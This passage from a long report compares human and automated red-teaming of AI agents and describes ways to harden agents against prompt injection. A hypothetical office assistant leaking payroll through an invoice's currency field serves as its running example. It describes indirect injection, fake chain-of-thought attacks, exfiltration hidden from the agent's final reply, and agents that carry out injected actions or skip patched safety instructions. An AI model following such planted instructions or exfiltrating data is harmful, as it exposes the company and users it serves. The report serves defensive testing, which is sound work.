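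These observations suggest that text from an invoice might control part of an outgoing web request. The tester can check this by typing a harmless marker in the currency field and looking for it in the web service's log. If it appears there, the tester has found a possible way to send data out of the company before trying to steal any.

Next, the tester tries to combine this weakness with others. Showing a folder path in an error message is a minor fault, while the account's access to the whole drive and the web request are there for convenience and functionality. Together they may let a supplier find the payroll and get the assistant to send it out. A scanner that rated each one separately might report nothing serious.

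The final report lists the steps that reproduce the leak, the evidence for it, and what an attacker would need to know or control. It also recommends which step of the attack to block. A filter on the currency field would stop only this leak, but restricting the assistant's account to the invoice folders would also stop many others.

*Agents of Chaos* was open-ended, so it produced case studies and no success rates. To measure a success rate, organisers have to fix the scenarios in advance, as public competitions do.

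### Two public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on Gray Swan Arena, a website where people attack anonymised AI models for prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition on the same site in late 2025 that covered only indirect prompt injections.

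| | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Target models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41, of which 37 count in the results |
| Attempts | About 1,800,000 | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per success | About $2.80 | About $4.60 |

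Some scenarios in the earlier competition closely resemble the office tests. In one, a user persuades a medical assistant to look up and disclose another patient's records, which is similar to the office test involving the clerk and the payroll. In another, hostile log entries lead an agent to change file permissions across a system.

Participants succeeded much more often with planted content (indirect attacks) than with chat messages (direct attacks). Zou and colleagues report average success rates of 29.8% for indirect attacks on confidential data and 7.8% for direct ones. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. These rates are higher than the 3.4% in the table, probably because they are measured per user session, and a session can include several attempts. Participants also chose their own methods, so part of the difference between indirect and direct attacks may come from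 who tried each kind.

Dziemian and colleagues gave participants more information than most real outside attackers have. Participants could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack, and they knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. They could also try an attack, read the agent's response and revise the attack before submitting it for a verdict. They made about four attempts for each one they submitted. In most scenarios, a successful attack had to trigger the harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply.

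The attack success rate depends heavily on whether it is counted per attempt, per scenario or per submission. On Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts succeeded, but those successes covered 13 of the 37 scenarios (35.1%). On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant, 8.5% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in every scenario. Across all models, 12.8% of submissions succeeded, four times the rate per attempt, because participants mostly submitted attacks that already looked promising.

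For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. The participants therefore hadn't run out of working attacks when the competition ended, and another week would probably have produced more.

A few people accounted for a large share of the successes. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of attack that worked in several scenarios with only small changes in wording. Four of them each came from a single participant, and the largest family worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. An average over all participants is therefore a poor guide to what a company would get if it hired one of the best.

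### What GPT-Red's 84% and the humans' 13% measure

OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios from the late-2025 competition and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in them. In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and humans in 13%. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

The 13% figure for GPT-5.1 is hard to reconcile with the competition's own results. Dziemian and colleagues report that participants as a group broke Opus 4.5 in 35.1% of scenarios, the lowest share of any model. GPT-5.1's share was higher, even though its results cover only the final wave because it joined late.

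The paper on GPT-Red suggests a different calculation. Wallace and colleagues took a dataset of human-written attacks, removed each attack, had a model write a new one in its place, and compared the average success rates. So the 13% is probably the share of the stored human attacks that worked when OpenAI ran them on GPT-5.1.

Many of those attacks would have been written for other models. Dziemian and colleagues built their collection of 2,679 attacks by sampling from the successful attacks on each of the 13 models. When they reran the collection, the share that worked ranged from 2.5% on Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B, so 13% on GPT-5.1 would be unremarkable. But OpenAI's announcement describes the humans as attacking GPT-5.1 themselves, and neither document explains how OpenAI got the 13% figure.

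GPT-5.5, writing a single attack without any trial queries, had about the same average success rate as the humans. That would be surprising if the humans' rate came from weeks of practice on GPT-5.1, but not if most of their attacks were also new to that model.

The three attackers worked under very different conditions.

| | Human participants | GPT-5.5 without trial queries | GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|---|
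| Query access | Repeated attempts on any of the anonymised models | None | Repeated trials on GPT-5.1 |
| Time | About two weeks for the main scenarios, used as each person liked | One answer | As long as its limit on trials allowed |
| Incentive | A share of $40,000, across many models and scenarios | An instruction to attack | An instruction to attack, after training that rewarded success |
| Attack that counts | Probably a past success, often against another model | The only attack it wrote | The final version, after trials on the same target |

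GPT-Red may also have met GPT-5.1 before. It trained against a set of OpenAI's past models, and Wallace and colleagues don't list them all.

The comparison shows that GPT-Red can find a working attack in most fixed scenarios if it can practise on the target. Part of this success comes from the trial queries, which also raised GPT-5.5's success rate substantially. Some of the rest comes from training, because GPT-Red did better than GPT-5.5 after the same number of queries. It is still unknown how GPT-Red compares with a skilled person given the same practice on the same model.

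In a footnote, Wallace and colleagues warn that the result doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it doesn't consider. Its developers told MIT Technology Review (*Meet GPT-Red*, 2026) that it isn't very good at attacks that require a back-and-forth conversation or use images. The competition didn't test conversational attacks because the agent had only one turn to respond, whereas an office clerk could spend an afternoon leading the assistant towards the payroll one question at a time.

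### People against a search program

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) came closer to giving people and a program the same task. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, they tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They tested some of these defences in AgentDojo with both an automated search and a competition of over 500 participants.

Each participant received an ordinary task and an attacker's goal, and wrote the text that an outsider would plant. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. The search program used a language model to propose changes to earlier attacks and another model to score the results. It kept promising versions and repeated the process for up to 800 queries per scenario.

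The human and automated tests had 29 scenarios in common, each a combination of a defence and a model.

| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Search program, one run | 69% |
| The two other participants who tried all 29 | Below 69% |

The human red-teamers' 100% success rate counts a scenario as broken if any one of them succeeded, and up to several hundred people tried each scenario. The automated program had a single run. Nasr and colleagues expect that it would have done considerably better with several independent runs, because its results varied a lot between runs.

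It is fairer to compare the program with one person, and that gap is small. The best participant's 75% and the program's 69% differ by about two of the 29 scenarios. The participant also chose how much effort to spend on each scenario, so the result doesn't establish that an expert is better than the program, let alone that an average participant is.

People needed fewer queries than the program. The best participant used as few as 50, while the program used 800 to reach 69%, though it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. A tester with queries left at that point would probably do better to restart the search than to continue it.

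A large group of testers can find successful attacks even when very few attempts work. Against GPT-5 mini with a defence in place, between 0.2% and 1.3% of submissions succeeded, depending on the defence and the model's settings. One tester making 50 attempts at those rates could easily find nothing and conclude that the defence worked.

The same competition shows why crowds are poor at measuring small improvements. Participants attacked each scenario with and without the defence, and often did better with it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate rose from 28.8% to 43.7% with Spotlighting, which marks which parts of the context to trust, and from 9.3% to 23.8% with PromptGuard, a filter that looks for injections. This is probably because people reused attacks that had worked on the other version of the challenge, or because different people entered each version, rather than because the defences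 helped the attackers.

The prizes also influenced what people submitted. Nasr and colleagues paid $200 for the shortest working attack in each challenge and another $14,600 to the seven top scorers. People who had already succeeded therefore had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions. The success rate includes all of these versions, while the search program only had to succeed once.

This result is from 2025, and the program was a model prompted in a search loop that had not been trained to attack. It was tested against people who could practise on the target. The GPT-Red study tested a trained attacker against what were probably old human attacks. Nobody has published a test of GPT-Red on the same 29 scenarios, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

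### When people write scripts

Human red-teamers also automate parts of their work. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), by the security company Dreadnode, uses records from Crucible, the company's collection of AI hacking challenges. It counts each pairing of a user and a challenge as one case.

| Approach | Share of cases solved |
|---|---|
| Manual only | 47.6% |
| Any automation (347 cases) | 69.5% |
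| Automated only (160 of the 347) | 76.9% |
| Automated and manual sessions combined (187 of the 347) | 63.1% |

Only 3–5% of users automated anything. The rest may be missing an opportunity, as the study concludes, but users decided for themselves whether to write a script. Those who did were probably more experienced on average, and they may have chosen challenges that suit a script, such as finding a password by testing many guesses. If either explanation is right, the 22-point gap overstates what a typical user would gain from automation.

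The last two rows also don't show that human involvement lowers the success rate. A user whose script fails will often try the challenge by hand, but one whose script solves it immediately has no reason to, so the combined group would contain more of the hard cases. To measure the effect of automation, Dreadnode would have to assign methods at random.

### What the red-teaming tools automate

Several open-source tools automate the repetitive parts of a test. Three widely used ones are NVIDIA's garak, Microsoft's PyRIT, and Promptfoo. They divide the work similarly but use different names for the parts.

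| Part of the work | garak | PyRIT | Promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply adversarial prompts | Probes, mostly ready-made | Sets of starting prompts that the tester selects or writes | Plugins, which write prompts to suit a description of the application |
| Rewrite or develop them | Buffs | Converters, and attack routines that can hold a conversation | Strategies |
| Connect to the system under test | Generators | Targets | Targets |
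| Judge the result | Detectors | Scorers | Graders |

garak works much like a conventional vulnerability scanner. The tester points it at a model, it sends a large set of known attacks, and it reports which ones worked. PyRIT is a library for people who want to design their own tests. A tester can write a short program that gives an attacker model a goal, lets it talk to the target for several turns and stores every exchange. With Promptfoo, a developer lists the tests in a configuration file, and the same tests can run automatically whenever the application changes.

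Ready-made prompts are quick to run, but passing a scan shows only that a model resists the prompts in it. The model's developers may well have trained it on those same prompts. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, AgentDojo's standard fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 mini, with or without a defence. Their search program succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of cases, and half of those successes took no more than 58 queries.

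None of these tools includes the rules for who may read the payroll, so a tester using one on the office assistant has to supply the list of permissions and the planted salary. The tester also has to connect the tool to the whole agent, not just to the underlying model, and write a scorer that checks the file access log and the web service's log. A detector that reads only the assistant's reply would miss payroll data sent out in a web request.

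People also still decide what counts as a failure. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should complement human judgement because red-teaming has no standard definition of success. It also argues for protecting testers' expertise and well-being, and compares red-teaming with content moderation, where automation has also changed people's work. A company that automates all the easy tests may leave its junior testers with nothing to learn on.

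### Cost, coverage and repeatability

The prize money in the two competitions on Gray Swan Arena comes to a few dollars per successful attack. That figure excludes the cost of designing the scenarios, running the models and judging the results, and the time of participants who won nothing. Participants in the late-2025 competition made an average of 585 attempts each. An expert who charges by the day would cost far more per attack, but would also choose the goals and write the report.

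Automated attacks can be much cheaper than attacks by human testers. AutoRedClaw, which generates attacks on OpenClaw, produced its successful attacks for at most $0.10 each. Most of the expense of automation comes earlier, in building the environment or training the attacker. A human tester may therefore be cheaper for a company that plans to test one assistant once, but automation soon recovers its upfront cost if the company plans to test twenty assistants after every update.

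In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI argues for automation on the grounds that human exercises take a long time to design and run and can't produce enough varied attacks to train a model on.

A program can also give every scenario in a set the same number of attempts, while people in a competition concentrate on targets they expect to beat. In the earlier competition, OpenAI's o3 model was added late, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated its attack success rate. By then the participants had had time to learn what worked on the other models. But even coverage is useful only if the set includes the right scenarios. A program that tests all of the supplier's attacks on the invoice skill will not reveal that the clerk can read the payroll unless somebody adds a scenario for the clerk.

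An attack that works once may fail the next time, whether a person or a program wrote it. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, though at least half still worked on the Claude and GPT models. Rerunning an attack a hundred times would be tedious for a person, but a program can do it and estimate how often the attack works, which helps the company judge how urgent the repair is.

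People can also find an attack once and leave the repetition to a program. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 attacks from their competition and replayed them on 19 models, including two that weren't in the competition. One attack per scenario made the models break their rules in 20–60% of scenarios, and with ten attacks the share approached 100% for most models. These models are from early 2025 and newer ones may resist the same attacks, but the method works for any collection that a company keeps up to date.

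### Novelty and refusals

OpenAI's main example of an original discovery by GPT-Red is the fake chain-of-thought attack, in which planted text imitates the target's private reasoning. MIT Technology Review reports that a separate team of researchers found a very similar attack around the same time, in a hackathon that OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI says GPT-Red found its version before that team first wrote about theirs, and has updated its paper to acknowledge the other work.

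People seem to have used the idea even earlier. Zou and colleagues list text that mimics a model's internal reasoning among the common strategies in their competition, which ended in April 2025. In the late-2025 competition, it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified, at 4.3%. GPT-Red's version may have been more elaborate, and OpenAI reports that it arose in training without anyone suggesting it. Still, the example is weak evidence that a program can invent a class of attack that people haven't thought of.

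Nasr and colleagues likewise noticed no completely new strategy among their search program's attacks. The program tried many disguises, formats and languages, but all were already known.

Automated red-teamers seem better at improving attacks than at inventing them. Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, told MIT Technology Review that, compared with a human red-teamer, the model is very good at finding exactly what will work and extremely persistent once it has discovered an attack. This is useful to defenders even when the attacks aren't new, because a known kind of attack that works reliably does more harm than an original one that works once.

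An attacker model can also refuse to write the attack, which a hired tester won't do. Kang and colleagues saw refusals rise sharply when the target agent had to write the attacks on itself. For some of their smaller experiments, Wallace and colleagues used an internal "helpful-only" model, one without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Outsiders rarely have access to such a model from a leading developer. They can train a small open model instead, as PISmith does, but it may lack some of the ability that makes a large attacker model useful.

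A tester should therefore count the attacker model's refusals separately. If the model refuses to write half the attacks and the log records only "no attack found", the target will look more secure than it is. Refusals can also be selective. The attacker model might test whether the assistant writes a wrong ledger code but refuse to test whether it leaks passwords, and the assistant would then seem better at protecting passwords even though this was never tested.

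### Which tasks suit people and which suit programs

The studies support dividing the work between automated tools and human testers more than they support relying on either alone. Jessica Ji, who works on AI security at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told MIT Technology Review that it would be very useful to know where human testing is most needed. The table gives a provisional answer for the office assistant. Its rows on exploration and chaining are based more on how manual testing works than on measurements, because none of the comparisons tested those skills.

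| Task | Who should start | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what an attacker might want and where they could get in | Person | Current attacker models mostly receive the goal and the insertion point |
| Find wording that gets one known goal past the assistant | Program | It can make hundreds of attempts and learn from each |
| Lead the assistant to the payroll over a long conversation | Person | GPT-Red's developers describe this as a weakness |
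| Combine small faults in the skill, the account and the network | Person | Each fault may look harmless in a scan |
| Produce many variants of an attack that already works | Program | Variation is cheap, and GPT-Red is persistent at it |
| Compare two versions of the assistant | Program | Both versions can face the same attacks and the same budget |
| Settle a disputed result | Person | The answer depends on what the company meant to allow |

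OpenAI combines automated testing with human red-teaming. MIT Technology Review reports that people still find attacks that GPT-Red misses, and that OpenAI's team sometimes gives GPT-Red one of these attacks and asks for all the variations.

The company with the office assistant could do the same on a smaller scale. A tester might spend a few days exploring the system, find the chain from the currency field to the payroll, and write it up as a scenario with a planted secret, an insertion point and a check on the web service's log. An attacker model could search for other wordings that produce the same leak, and the company could rerun all the tests whenever it changed the model, the invoice skill or the account's permissions. The tester would need to come back when the assistant gained a new tool, because the existing scenarios wouldn't cover it.

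## Using the attacks found to harden agents and skills

Suppose the tester has found the route from the supplier's currency field to the payroll, and an attacker model has written thirty attacks that cause the leak. The company could switch to a better-trained model, correct the invoice skill or remove some of the assistant's access. Any of these might stop all thirty attacks, but they differ in how well they would protect against new ones.

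### From a finding to a retest

The tester first confirms the leak. They reset the test environment, plant a new random string in the payroll and run the attack twenty times, then do the same with an ordinary currency code in the field. If the string gets out in twelve of the attacked runs and none of the ordinary ones, the supplier's text caused the leak, and the attack works often enough to need an urgent fix.

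The tester then diagnoses the leak, which happened because the assistant followed the supplier's text, the skill copied the currency field into a web request, and the account could read the payroll. The tester changes one of these conditions at a time and reruns the attack. Often any one of several changes would have prevented the leak, so the company also has to consider what else each change would prevent.

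| Repair | In the office | Who can make it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | The model learns to ignore instructions in an invoice | The model's developer, or the company if it runs an open model | Attacks unlike those in the training data |
| Repair the skill | A script accepts only currency codes from a fixed list | The skill's author, or the company in its own copy | Web requests the assistant makes without using the script |
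| Remove a permission | The assistant's account can read only invoices, purchase orders and the ledger | The IT department | Misuse of the access that remains |

To stop the junior clerk's attack, the company has to change the access the assistant gets when it serves the clerk. The attack contains no hidden instruction for a model to recognise, and the invoice skill has no fault to correct.

After the repair, the tester replays the thirty attacks, but a filter that blocked exactly those thirty texts would pass this replay. The tester therefore also has the attacker model search for new attacks on the repaired system, with at least the same query budget as before. Finally, the tester reruns the ordinary invoices, including some in foreign currencies, to check that the assistant still works.

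A retest in which every attack fails is weaker evidence than it looks. The probability that *n* independent attempts all fail, (1 − *p*)^*n*, falls to 5% when the success rate *p* is roughly 3/*n*. Fifty failures in a row therefore rule out only success rates above about 6%, with 95% confidence.

### What retraining did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI included GPT-Red's attacks in the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6, and had used attacks from GPT-Red's weaker predecessors in the same way since GPT-5.2. Wallace and colleagues report the following results.

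| Test | Where the attacks came from | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Human attacks from the late-2025 competition | A fixed collection, replayed | Resisted 100%, after a correction for one scoring error |
| The same competition's scenarios, held out from training | GPT-Red, writing new attacks with trial queries | Less than 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | An attacker model that specialised in them | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
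| Hardest held-out sets | Strong attacks, datasets and a whole domain kept out of training | Resisted from just over 50% to 89%, depending on the set |

The results differ mostly because the tests select attacks differently. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red starts from scratch, and the results include its failed attempts. Wallace and colleagues made one of the hardest sets by running attacks several times against a defender and ranking them by success rate. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half, so the test contained only attacks that had already done well. Other sets came from datasets GPT-5.6 had never trained on, or from agentic coding, which OpenAI had left out of this part of the training.

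On the worst of these sets, almost half the attacks still counted as successes. Some of these may be scoring errors. Wallace and colleagues say that ambiguous cases and faulty labels sometimes keep any model from reaching 100%, but they don't estimate how many cases are affected, so the true failure rate is uncertain.

The rise from 5.2% to 95.9% is for a single family of direct injections. GPT-Red also uses fake chain-of-thought attacks, so GPT-5.6 was probably trained on them. The result is good evidence that a model can learn to resist a known technique. It is weaker evidence of GPT-Red's contribution, because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 are several releases apart and differ in many other ways.

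Wallace and colleagues isolated that contribution better in a smaller experiment. They trained copies of a small GPT-5-series model against three attackers: a prompted model, a prompted model with trial queries, and an attacker that kept learning through self-play. Training against the self-play attacker gave the fastest improvement and the most robust final model on held-out direct injections.

OpenAI produced all of these figures, having trained the attacker and the defender, built the tests and scored them. GPT-Red also helped both to train and to test GPT-5.6, so the low rate in the competition scenarios may partly reflect that GPT-5.6 has learned to resist GPT-Red's particular style of attack. A different attacker might do better. Real attacks would be harder, though, because OpenAI's products surround the model with safeguards that OpenAI left out of that test.

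### When more attacks gave a weaker defence

OpenAI's approach depends on generating a great many attacks. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) found that a larger collection of attacks can give a weaker defence than a smaller one. The study used RL-Hammer and PISmith, two smaller attackers trained by reinforcement learning.

PISmith and RL-Hammer each attacked the open model Qwen3-4B on 560 tasks from the AgentDyn benchmark, and the team kept every successful attack. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded at least once on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The team then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen3-4B on each set of attacks, rewarding it for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

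The test used 40 tasks from AgentDojo and three attacks that neither copy had trained on. One was a fixed attack that imitates chat formatting, and the other two were search programs that could revise an attack about 250 times per task. He and colleagues report the result of the most successful attack on each copy. The copy trained on PISmith's attacks carried out the attacker's goal in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's attacks did so in 11.

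Approximate 95% intervals for these rates are 33% to 63% and 16% to 43%. They overlap, so chance could explain some or all of the gap. They also leave out variation between training runs. The tasks were unusually vulnerable because, as Zorz (2026) explains in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, He and colleagues chose ones in which simple attacks had already worked on an unprotected Qwen3-4B. Neither rate therefore estimates how often an attack would succeed on ordinary tasks.

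He and colleagues repeated the comparison with another model, Llama 3.1 8B, and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy the actions it took when there was no attack. They also tested a third collection, from their own attacker, PIPETTE-Red. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, in which the strongest attack succeeded.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
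|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but only the first gap is large, and the others are one or two tasks. The Llama results are also weak evidence about the effect of collection size, because PISmith's collection for that model had only 112 more attacks than RL-Hammer's.

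A low attack success rate in the table can also come from a model that no longer works well. Llama completed 40.2% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks before training and 15.5% after supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks, so some attacks may have failed because the agent stopped early.

### Rewarding new techniques

He and colleagues suspect that the attackers kept repeating a few techniques, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished. PISmith rewards variety in the attacker's output, and RL-Hammer's developers tried rewarding differences between attacks. But both methods measure variety in the text rather than in the technique, and RL-Hammer earned its rewards by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A defender trained on thousands of versions of one technique learns to resist that technique and little else.

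To measure repetition, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. An algorithm then reduced these descriptions to a short list of recurring techniques. Another model graded how fully the list explained a new attack, and the team converted the grade to a score *E* from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

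If an attacker keeps finding new techniques, its list of techniques should account for unfamiliar attacks increasingly well. With RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B, the average score for the chat-formatting attack levelled off at about 0.20. PISmith's score stopped improving or fell after the early rounds, while PIPETTE-Red's eventually reached about 0.60.

The fall in PISmith's score is a reason to treat the score with caution, since a growing collection can't lose the techniques already in it. He and colleagues suggest that common techniques crowd out rare ones when the algorithm builds its list. If so, the score measures how repetitive the collection is as well as what it covers. They didn't check the grading model against human judgements, and they don't claim that repetition is the only cause of the weaker defence.

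PIPETTE-Red adds a reward for coverage:

*R*(coverage) = *G* × (1 − *E*),

where *G* = 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 otherwise. An unsuccessful attack earns nothing, however original it is, and a successful one earns little if the list already explains it. The program rebuilds the list as training goes on, so a new technique stops paying once the attacker has used it. The resulting collection gave the strongest defence in all four comparisons. It was also the largest, with 8,299 attacks for Qwen3-4B, so size by itself does no harm and may have helped.

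The other half of PIPETTE changes how the defending agent trains. The agent learns to check whether the latest tool result contains instructions, and whether each action it plans serves the user's request. It also gets feedback on individual pieces of its output. The training program has a record of which text is the injection, so it can calculate how likely the agent would be to write each piece if told to ignore that text or if told to obey it. Training favours the pieces that are more likely when the agent is told to ignore the injection. An agent that ignores the attack but then abandons the invoice can learn which part of its behaviour was wrong.

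With both halves in place, Qwen3-4B completed 65.0% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.9% before training. Fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded an average of 0.48% of the time. The search programs succeeded more often against the three models He and colleagues tried them on.

| Model | Tasks broken before PIPETTE | Tasks broken after PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
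| GPT-OSS-20B | 37 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

These results come from the stronger of the two programs, which used a small 4-billion-parameter model to write its attacks and had no instructions about how PIPETTE works. A more capable attacker with a larger budget might break more tasks. PIPETTE also trains the defender only once, so it can't correct weaknesses that first appear in the retrained model. Under attack, Qwen3.6-27B completed 97.5% of users' tasks before training and 87.5% to 90% afterwards.

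### Repairing a skill

A company that can't retrain its model may still be able to edit its skills. *SKILLSECURER* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026) automates this. A language model reads the whole skill folder without running anything and lists the problems it finds, with a quotation for each. The program discards any finding whose quotation doesn't appear in the skill. The model then proposes the smallest change that would remove each problem.

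The team tested detection on 345 poisoned skills. Skill-Inject supplied 165, and the model DeepSeek V4 Pro made the other 180 by adding nine kinds of attack, one at a time, to each of 20 skills. A detection counted only if the finding identified the planted attack. With Claude Sonnet 5 as its model, SkillSecurer found all 345. Cisco's Skill Scanner, using the same model, flagged every Skill-Inject case but identified the planted attack in only about 79% of them. In the other cases, repairing what it quoted would have left the attack in place.

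The 180 generated cases are the fairer test, because Mecca and colleagues chose Sonnet 5 for its perfect score on the other 165. With DeepSeek V4 Pro instead of Sonnet 5, SkillSecurer's detection rate on the generated cases fell to 91.7%.

Real skills are harder to assess because their flaws are not known in advance. SkillSecurer flagged 45 of 130 skills that another benchmark had labelled normal, and at least two of three human reviewers confirmed 74 of the 87 findings. It also flagged 168 (17.6%) of 954 popular skills from the marketplace skills.sh, and reviewers confirmed 84 of a sample of 100 findings. They judged the confirmed findings to be careless weaknesses rather than deliberate attacks.

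SkillSecurer produced a complete patch for 75 of the 84 confirmed findings. Reviewers considered 65 of those patches effective, so about 77% of the findings had a patch that looked adequate on review. Most of the missing patches were for two extremely long skills.

Mecca and colleagues then attacked five of the flagged skills in an isolated container. They left the installed skills unchanged and put the attacks in outside content, such as a support ticket or a web page. They ran each skill with six models and counted an attack only if they could independently verify its effect.

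| Weakness in the skill | Models on which the attack worked, original skill | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Exposes a logged-in browser session | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Runs web content in the shell | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Runs code submitted by an outside contributor | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Inserts a request parameter into a shell command unsafely | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Forwards a login credential to a third party | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

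Overall, successful attacks fell from 13 of 30 runs to 3. Those three attacks succeeded even though the patches contained correct instructions. The patch for the browser skill required the agent to show a warning and wait for the user's consent, but DeepSeek V4 Flash ran the script straight away. The patch for the credential skill put the prohibition on the transfer in a troubleshooting section, and two models completed the task without reaching it.

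Every model described the attacks on the second and third skills as suspicious, but some still carried them out. A sentence telling the assistant to be careful with the currency field would therefore be a poor fix for the invoice skill. The check belongs in the script that builds the web request, where it applies to every invoice the script handles.

Mecca and colleagues didn't test whether the patched skills still worked. A script that rejected all foreign currencies would also stop the leak, so the retest has to include ordinary invoices.

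### Removing permissions

Both a retrained model and a rewritten instruction can fail when the attacker finds the right text. For a given attack,

P(harm) = P(the agent attempts the action) × P(the system allows it | attempted).

Retraining lowers the first factor, but a low success rate may not be enough against a persistent attacker. If 4% of attempts succeed, 25 attempts could give the attacker up to a 64% chance (1 − 0.96²⁵) of succeeding at least once. Removing a permission can make the second factor zero, and then the number of attempts no longer matters.

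The principle of least privilege limits each party to the access it needs. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* attributes privilege escalation in agents to a lack of such limits.

For the clerk's attack, the company can let the assistant open only what both it and the person it serves may open. With *R* again the set of permitted pairs, the assistant's access while serving user *u* becomes

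{ *x* : (*u*, *x*) ∈ *R* and (assistant, *x*) ∈ *R* }.

The assistant can't open the payroll for the clerk, because the clerk isn't allowed to open it. This rule isn't enough against the supplier, because if the payroll manager processes an invoice, the assistant could then open the payroll. The company should therefore also limit invoice tasks to the invoice folders, whoever starts them. *SkillScope* (2026) applies a similar test to skills, restricting each sensitive action unless the user's task both permits and requires it.

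A tester can check these limits without finding a working injection. In AgentDojo, *Bounded Agents* (2026) simulates a completely compromised model by inserting the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. In the office, the test program would wait until the assistant opens the invoice and then request the payroll through the assistant's own account. If the system blocks the request, a cleverer attack in the invoice won't get that file. The tester should first run the same check without the limits, because some inserted calls fail even then if the agent hasn't yet collected the data they need.

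It is hard to decide which permissions a task needs. *Progent* (2025) always allows harmless read-only tools and has a language model write further rules for each task, which it can update as the task proceeds. This saves the company from writing every rule by hand. But if the model revises permissions after reading an invoice, the supplier's text could manipulate those revisions, so the tester should attack that step too.

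Strict rules can make an agent much less useful. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two policies on AgentDojo with an agent based on GPT-4o. Both reduced the attack success rate below 1%. The agent completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks under a policy that tracks where data came from, but only 33.2% under a stricter control on the flow of information. It completed 83.7% with AgentDojo's own filter, in which a model selects the tools for each request in advance. However, the filter is less precise because, like SkillGuard's capability lists, it can't permit the exchange-rate request without also permitting other uses of the same web tool.

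A defense's effect on ordinary tasks also depends on the agent. He and colleagues tested CaMeL, a system in which one model plans the actions from the user's request alone and another, without tools, reads the untrusted data. With Qwen3-4B, it reduced the average success rate of fixed attacks from 33.3% to 1.7%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 61.9% to 57.7%. With Llama 3.1 8B, task completion rose by one percentage point. Planning in advance works badly when the next step depends on what a document contains, for example when an invoice refers to a second purchase order.

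The office assistant would lose little if the company blocked its access to the payroll and allowed it to send web requests only to the exchange-rate service, containing only a currency code and a date. The clerk would have to look up some things by hand, and the IT department would have to update the rules whenever the assistant got a new task. But the assistant needs write access to the ledger, so a supplier could still try to make it record a false total. The company could ask a person to approve any entry that differs from the purchase order, though this would take up some of the time the assistant was meant to save.
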